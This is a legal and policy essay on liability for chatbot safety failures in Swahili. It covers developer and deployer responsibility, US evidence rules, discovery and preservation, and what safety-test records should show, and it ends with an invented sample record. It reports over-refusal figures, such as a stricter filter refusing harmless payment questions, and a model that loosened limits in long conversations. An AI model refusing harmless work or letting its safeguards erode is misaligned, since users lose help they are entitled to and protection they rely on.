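| Fix | Deployer that buys access | Deployer that runs an open model | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Only if the developer offers it | Yes | Yes |
| Repair using activations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Filter, with or without translation | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it hosts the model |
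| Declining a language | Yes | Yes | Only for all its customers at once |

A deployer that buys access to a model cannot retrain it, but can test it, add a filter or choose another model. If the developer had warned that the model did not support Swahili and the deployer offered it to Swahili speakers anyway, the deployer should bear most of the responsibility. The developer should bear more if it had listed Swahili as supported and withheld a bad test result.

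The deployer's share also grows if it retrains the model. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) found that retraining on harmless data in several languages raised the rate of answers that a filter flagged as unsafe, most of all in Korean, which was not one of the training languages. The result comes from one family of models and one filter, and part of the increase may reflect how the filter handles Korean. Still, a deployer that retested only the training languages would have missed the increase in Korean. The paper advises retesting every language the product serves.

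A replay can help separate the two companies' contributions. If the developer's original model refuses the Swahili message 90 times out of 100 and the deployer's retrained version refuses it 40 times, the retraining is the likely cause. If the original also refuses about 40 times, the weakness came from the developer, though the deployer could still have found it by testing.

The injured person may not need to settle any of this. Under the new EU directive, when the maker of a product and the maker of a defective component are both liable, the claimant can recover the full amount from either, and the companies then divide it between themselves. Some US states also allow full recovery from either company, while others limit each to its own share of the fault, so a Swahili speaker who sues only an insolvent start-up could end up with very little. The user can still sue the developer even if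 the start-up has agreed by contract to cover the developer's losses.

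## The evidence a deployer would have to produce

An expert can replay the Swahili conversation only if the deployer kept the model version, system prompt, filters and settings behind it. The deployer also holds most of the other evidence, such as the number of Swahili users, the test results and any emails about them. A court can order the deployer to hand over much of this material, but a jury may not hear it. Testimony about a safety test must first meet the rules on expert evidence.

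### Rule 702 and the *Daubert* factors

In US federal courts, someone who interprets a safety test for a jury will normally testify as an expert. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. The rule has expressly stated this "more likely than not" standard since 2023. Before then, many courts left these requirements for the jury to weigh, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judges and lawyers who draft changes to the rules.

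Judges often assess reliability using factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a Supreme Court case about whether an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects.

| *Daubert* factor | What a judge could ask about a Swahili safety test |
|---|---|
| Testability | Can another expert rerun the same requests on the same version? |
| Peer review | Have outside researchers examined the requests and labelling rules? |
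| Error rate | How often do the labellers mistake a harmful Swahili answer for a safe one? |
| Standards | Did the testers fix the labelling rules and pass level in advance? |
| General acceptance | Do researchers in the field test safeguards this way? |

The error rate here is how often the test is wrong, not how often the chatbot gives harmful answers. A very accurate test might show that a chatbot gives harmful answers 30% of the time, and a very inaccurate one might show 1%.

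Many researchers use judge models to label answers but, as described earlier, tend to trust them too much. A deployer that points only to this common practice may therefore fail to establish general acceptance, at least for a language in which nobody has checked the judge model.

The factors are flexible, and in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) the Supreme Court extended the judge's task to experts who rely on experience. A native speaker who calls an answer harmful would have to explain how they reached that conclusion.

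Both sides' experts also need evidence that fits the product. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer relied partly on studies in which researchers injected infant mice with massive doses of a chemical. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of his experts' testimony because the gap between such data and their opinion was too wide. A deployer has a similar problem if it tested only the underlying model, or tested its product only in English. A claimant has it too if their expert has read many papers about Swahili but never tested the chatbot in dispute.

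State courts can apply different rules. California's courts, where the coordinated ChatGPT cases are pending, have not adopted *Daubert* and still ask whether a new scientific technique has gained general acceptance.

### Labels from a judge model

If an expert relies on a judge model's labels, Rule 702 applies to that reliance. It is less clear what happens if the deployer calls an employee instead of an expert to present a spreadsheet of labels, and that employee only ran the judge model and cannot say how well it reads Swahili.

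The Advisory Committee drafted Rule 707 to fill this gap by applying the same reliability requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, and that the public could comment until February 2026. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, telling the Committee that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

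In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised the draft but decided not to advance it before consulting technology experts in the fall. Even if the committee revives the proposal, it is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The accompanying note suggests that judges consider whether:

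- the training data represent the population in the case;
- anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- the system keeps records that let others reproduce its output;
- independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it.

These questions suit a Swahili test very well, and a lawyer can already put them to an expert under Rule 702.

The draft would not cover the chatbot's harmful answer, because the claimant offers that answer as the cause of the harm, not as an expert opinion. The deployer might still dispute whether the user's screenshot is genuine. The user now needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is. The Committee is holding a second draft in reserve for AI fakes, which would set a stricter test for the user, but only after the deployer presented evidence of fabrication. The deployer's own log of the conversation would usually settle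 whether the screenshot is genuine.

### Discovery and privilege

Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in discovery, within limits that depend on the size and importance of the case. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases will seek internal safety evaluations, red-teaming records, product-planning messages and documents about known risks.

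The Swahili speaker's lawyer should ask for test results in every language. If the deployer tested in 11 languages but not Swahili, the reason may be revealing. The deployer could object that its Polish results are irrelevant, but it would have trouble withholding the English ones, which are the natural comparison. A judge can order both sides to keep the test requests and harmful answers confidential.

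Companies sometimes try to withhold test reports as privileged. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that it does not protect the underlying facts. If a deployer's chatbot answered 14 of 400 harmful requests, sending the spreadsheet to a lawyer does not make that fact privileged, though the deployer can keep its questions to the lawyer private.

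A separate rule protects material that a party prepares because it expects litigation. Disputes over data breaches suggest how courts would apply the rule to red-team reports. In 2020 a federal magistrate judge ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on the bank's data breach, although its law firm had overseen the work. The bank already had a contract with the consultant for similar services, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. Target ran an ordinary investigation of its breach alongside a separate one for its lawyers, and in 2015 a court let it withhold most of the material from the second.

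A deployer that red-teams every release will struggle to protect the reports from disclosure simply by copying in a lawyer. It may be able to protect a separate analysis that its lawyers order after a complaint.

Claiming protection can also backfire. A claimant can generally use a company's own statements against it, but the company needs an exception to the hearsay rule to offer them in its own favour. One exception covers routine business records, but in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) the Supreme Court held that a railway's accident report did not qualify because the railway had prepared it mainly for litigation. A deployer that tells the judge its red-team report was prepared for litigation would struggle to show the same report to the jury later as a routine record.

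### Evidence of later repairs

As described earlier, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 limits the use of later repairs as proof of fault or a defect. Suppose the Swahili speaker is hurt in June, the deployer runs a test in July that finds a 9% unsafe-response rate, and the deployer adds a filter in August. The rule covers the filter, but several federal appeals courts have held that it does not cover an investigation after an accident, so the jury may well hear about the July test.

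The rule also does not cover a repair made before this user's injury, even if the deployer made it because someone else was hurt. California's courts do not apply the state's version of the rule to strict product liability claims, under *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). A claimant there could present the August filter as evidence that the June design was defective.

### Keeping logs and old versions

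A company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A letter from the user's family describing the Swahili conversation would probably trigger this duty. If the deployer normally deletes logs after 30 days and the letter arrives 20 days after the conversation, the deployer has ten days to stop the deletion.

Federal Rule 37(e) applies when a company loses electronic evidence it should have kept because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and nothing can replace that evidence. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can take measures to correct the harm. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company, or enter judgment against it, only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. A deployer that lost the log through an ordinary deletion schedule before anyone complained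 would probably face no penalty under this rule, but it would have lost its best means of defending itself.

Preserving records can conflict with users' privacy. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. An order in the Swahili case could be much narrower, perhaps covering this user's account and the relevant software versions.

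Old model versions are harder to keep than logs. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, 3.6 in July, 3.7 in August and 3.8 at the start of September. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists several model updates from October 2026. A complaint that takes four months to arrive may concern a model several versions old.

A deployer that buys access to a model cannot store a copy, but it can save its system prompt, filter and settings, and ask the developer in writing to keep the model available. The claimant can also subpoena the developer. A contract term requiring the developer to keep the model available would be safer, since the developer may retire it before anyone sues.

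### How a regulator gets the same material

Discovery generally covers documents that already exist. A company that never tested in Swahili has no Swahili results to hand over, and the claimant cannot ordinarily use a document request to make it run a test. A regulator can often require more than existing documents.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies that offer AI companions, including OpenAI and Character Technologies, to submit special reports on how they test for and monitor harm to children. The FTC can do this without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and the companies have to write answers as well as search their files. It could also ask for the same information for each language.

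The European Commission can demand information and inspect premises under the Digital Services Act, and under the AI Act it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself. The Digital Services Act also requires the largest services to pay for an independent audit every year and to give auditors access to the necessary data and premises (Zornetta, 2026). Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* examined the audit reports of 19 platforms and search engines and found significant discrepancies in how the companies had carried out their transparency duties. Companies' reports can therefore be unreliable even when the law requires them.

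Zornetta compares these audits to audits of banks, in which the auditor checks the bank's procedures for spotting suspicious payments rather than reviewing every payment. Likewise, a chatbot auditor could trace how the company produced its Swahili figure and would not have to relabel every answer. But platform auditors lack the decades of settled standards that financial auditors have.

A regulator can investigate without satisfying *Daubert*, though it may have to satisfy it if it takes the deployer to a US court. Most federal appeals courts hold that a deployer that gives a privileged document to a regulator also loses the document's protection against private claimants.

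### What to record before a test

A good record begins with the languages served and the number of conversations in each. These numbers show whether the deployer could have foreseen Swahili users and whether it tested the most common languages first. An opponent would challenge the software that identified the languages. Suppose the invented chatbot has 10 million conversations a month, of which 100,000 are in Swahili. If the software wrongly labels 0.5% of the others as Swahili, it adds 49,500 conversations to the Swahili count. It may also label messages that mix Swahili and English as English. A Swahili speaker would find the first error by checking a few hundred conversations labeled Swahili, and the second by checking some from Kenya labeled English.

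The record should then give the pass levels and the date they were set, to show that the deployer did not choose a target it had already met. The other side will look through the document's edit history for a stricter draft, so it helps to send a dated copy to someone outside the company before testing. The record also needs a reason for choosing 2% rather than, say, 0.5%, because the date does not prove that the level was sensible.

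The record should state where the requests came from, who wrote or checked them, and how many those people rejected. These details help show that the test resembles what Swahili speakers type. One effective way to challenge the result is to ask whether the engineers had seen the requests before. If they adjusted the filter until it passed on the same 400 requests, the score is little evidence of how it handles others. The deployer can avoid this problem by keeping a second set that the engineers do not see.

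### What to record during a test

The raw answers are probably the most valuable part of the record, because they let the other side's expert label everything again. Missing answers would attract immediate attention because they could change the result. Suppose the deployer sends 400 requests and reports two harmful answers out of 388, or 0.5%. If the 12 missing answers were all harmful, the rate would be 14 out of 400, or 3.5%. The record should explain each missing answer, even if the cause was only a lost connection.

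The record should show how many known harmful Swahili answers the labellers or judge model received and how many they caught. An opponent will ask who chose those examples and whether the labellers had a reason to please the deployer. Contractors who lose work when a product fails have such a reason, so their judgements are weak evidence.

The results need confidence intervals and separate figures for each serious kind of harm. They should also cover every run, including those that the deployer stopped early or considered faulty. If discovery turns up unreported tests with worse results, the jury will question the results that the deployer did report.

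OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, to reflect most use. A deployer that offers several settings should also record which one it tested and which one each user had.

### What to record after a test

When a test finds a gap, the record should state who decided to accept it, why, and when that decision expires. This can show that the deployer weighed the risk as Judge Hand's formula requires. A claimant will read the reason aloud to the jury, who would react badly to "small market" but could at least assess "accepted until January because the stricter filter refused 11% of harmless questions".

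Records of fixes and retests help prove that the deployer acts on its findings. They also give a claimant evidence that a better safeguard was feasible. If the deployer waited eight months to start a fix that took two weeks, it will need to explain the delay.

The incident log should list complaints and confirmed harmful answers by language. It can show that the deployer knew about a problem, but an empty log is weak evidence of safety. Suppose the chatbot gives 12 harmful answers a month in Swahili and one recipient in 50 complains. The deployer would then receive about one complaint every four months, with roughly an even chance of receiving none in a given three-month period. If the complaint form is only in English, the deployer may receive none for years.

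Finally, the record must identify the version of the system that each piece of evidence covers. It should give the dates on which each combination of model, system prompt, filter and settings was in use. After a change, the deployer should either retest or write down why the earlier result still applies. The claimant's lawyer will look for changes made between the test and the conversation in dispute, and a shorter system prompt may matter as much as a new model.

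### What developers publish

A deployer that buys access to a model will want to rely on the developer's tests, which the developer usually reports in a system card or model card released with the model. Current cards are of limited use for judging a safeguard in a particular language.

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports tests of single harmful requests in English only. By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covered the seven languages listed earlier, but gave only one headline rate for all of them.

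That combined rate could be low even if the safeguard worked much worse in one language. With Anthropic's own system prompt, 0.47% of the answers facilitated harm. If the test used equal numbers of requests in each language and the rate was 0.1% in six of the seven languages, it would be about 2.7% in the seventh. The published margin of error of 0.08 percentage points applies only to the combined rate, so it would not rule this out.

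Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (April 2026) also combines all tested languages in its child safety and self-harm results. An unofficial summary of the card's appendix, *Section 8*, mentions "minimal differences" between the seven languages on harmful requests overall. This is mildly reassuring about those languages, but the description is second-hand, gives no figures, and concerns an older model.

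OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents its main tests of harmful requests by type of harm and does not mention languages when describing them. OpenAI built these tests from difficult real conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. The results are therefore better for comparing OpenAI's own models than for estimating how often a user in any language would receive a harmful answer.

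Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) includes an automated safety test "across multiple languages", but it reports only the change since Gemini 3.0 Pro, which was less than 0.2 percentage points. The change could be that small whether the model gave harmful answers to 1% of requests or to 20%. Google has since published a card for a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon.

None of these headline results is a refusal rate for a single language. A deployer also cannot use them to rank the companies, because each company chose its own requests and grading rules. Anthropic, for example, graded so strictly that it failed some answers that discouraged drug use but included practical detail.

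Cards can also change after publication. OpenAI corrected some of its GPT-6 Astra results on health questions 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test. A deployer that relies on a card should save a dated copy.

### What a deployer must test itself

A system card can help a deployer choose a model and see which languages the developer has tested. If Swahili is missing, the deployer is on notice that it needs evidence from elsewhere. The deployer should ask the developer for unpublished results by language. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limitations, though it does not specify languages.

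The deployer still has to test its own configuration. OpenAI ran the main tests in its card without the additional safeguards used in its products. Anthropic's results show how much such additions can matter. In long conversations about child safety, Anthropic judged Claude Fable 5.1's behaviour appropriate throughout in 84% of cases with no system prompt, and in 100% with the system prompt for its consumer product. A deployer using its own prompt cannot assume its result would be close to either figure.

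A deployer needs to test long conversations in Swahili separately. Reviewers at Anthropic noticed that a Claude model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set as a conversation continued. Anthropic used another Claude model to play the users in its tests of long conversations, and its description of those tests does not mention languages. A distressed person may talk to a chatbot for hours, so a deployer that tests only single Swahili requests could miss the most important failure, which is a limit that loosens as the conversation goes on.

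### Whether honest records discourage testing

Many company lawyers would worry about creating this record, since it gives a claimant a dated list of known problems. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, illustrate the risk with a hypothetical trial. A company turns off its safety features by default because internal figures show that users engage less when they see them. The choice seems reasonable to the engineers, but after a vulnerable user is harmed, the plaintiff's lawyers show a jury the company's emails and test results and argue that it could have designed the product differently.

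In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over a Pinto that caught fire. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, but the company had left out inexpensive fixes.

But Ford's main problem was ignoring the results. A company that doesn't test can still be liable for a risk it should have known about. The claimant can also test the live chatbot, and the deployer would then have no results of its own to respond with. According to the National Law Review, companies with thorough, documented testing are likely to be in a materially better position.

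In the earlier example of reasonable care, spending $60,000 a year on the Swahili safeguard cut the expected harm from $200,000 to $50,000. If the testing record doesn't affect injured people's chances of winning compensation, the deployer saves money only when they win it in more than 40% of cases. If the record is so damaging that everyone who is still injured wins compensation, the deployer saves money only when injured people would have won it in more than 55% of cases without the testing.

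The objection is partly right, because honest records can make testing less attractive. But in this example, if fewer than 40% of injured people would recover damages, the deployer had too little reason to test, regardless of what it recorded. A rate that low is a real possibility for speakers of low-resource languages, who may rarely sue.

Federal courts have mostly declined to protect companies' candid reviews of their own safety from disclosure. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an appeals court refused to protect a cruise line's routine safety reviews, partly because companies have other good reasons to conduct them. Congress gave hospitals more protection in a 2005 law, which lets them send analyses of medical errors to approved safety organisations without having to disclose those analyses to most claimants. Claimants can still obtain the patient's medical records.

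A similar law for chatbots could protect staff discussions about why a safeguard failed, but not the test results, traffic counts or versions. Protecting the results would go too far, because a Swahili speaker has few other ways to find out what the company knew. Even without a new law, a court can give companies more reason to test by treating the lack of any Swahili test as strong evidence of carelessness.

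### A sample record for Swahili

Suppose the deployer of the invented chatbot had completed this record in November 2026. All the figures are invented.

| Entry | Swahili record, November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Version | Purchased model 4.2, system prompt 31, filter 2.3, default settings. In use since October 28. |
| Traffic | Software counted 100,000 of September's 10 million conversations as Swahili. A speaker checked 300 of them, and 279 were Swahili. |
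| Pass levels, fixed October 1 | The top of the 95% interval must be below 2% for self-harm and below 5% for fraud. We must explain any gap from English above one point. |
| Requests | Four speakers from Kenya and Tanzania wrote them. A fifth rejected 37. A translator made English versions for comparison. |
| First self-harm test, October 12 | 14 harmful answers to 400 requests, or 3.5% (2.1% to 5.8%). Failed. |
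| Fix | Filter 2.3, which we added on October 28. |
| Self-harm retest, October 29 | 2 harmful answers to 400 new requests, or 0.5% (0.1% to 1.8%). Passed. English: 1 out of 400. |
| Fraud test, October 29 | 9 harmful answers to 400 requests, or 2.3% (1.2% to 4.2%). Passed. English: 2 out of 400. |
| Harmless requests refused | 21 out of 500 in Swahili and 13 out of 500 in English. |
| Labelling | Two speakers labelled every Swahili answer separately. We counted an answer as harmful if either did. On 50 known harmful answers, they caught 46 and 48. We have kept all answers. |
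| Accepted gap | Fraud, until January 31, 2027. A stricter filter refused 11% of harmless questions about mobile payments. The head of safety accepted the gap on October 30. |
| Incidents since January | Three complaints, one of them about a confirmed harmful answer on self-harm. The complaint form was only in English until August. |
| Untested dialect | Congolese Swahili, in 12 of the 279 conversations checked. We have not tested it and do not know how well refusals work. We could not find qualified reviewers. Test due by January 31, 2027. |
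| Not tested | Voice, and conversations of more than ten messages. |
| Preservation | We keep prompts, filters and logs for two years. The developer may withdraw model 4.2 in June 2027, after which we could not replay a conversation. |

Whether this record helps the deployer depends on when and how the user wrote. If the harmful conversation about self-harm happened on October 20, the record would hurt the deployer badly, because it would show that the deployer had known for eight days that the safeguard had failed its own standard and had left the chatbot running without the new filter. The deployer could reply that 16 days from test to fix is quick, but it would have to explain why it did not restrict conversations on the subject in the meantime.

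If the conversation took place on November 10 in standard Swahili, the record would be good evidence of reasonable care, though it would not prove that the chatbot refused this user. The retest would be much weaker evidence if the conversation had run to 60 messages.

A user who wrote in Congolese Swahili could use the record's entry on the untested dialect to show that the deployer knew what it had not checked. At the rate in the sample, about 4,000 conversations a month are in that dialect, so the deployer could not dismiss it as rare. Omitting the entry would have been worse, because the record would have implied that the results covered all Swahili speakers. The deployer's best defence would be proof that it had looked for reviewers, such as emails to translators in Goma or Lubumbashi.
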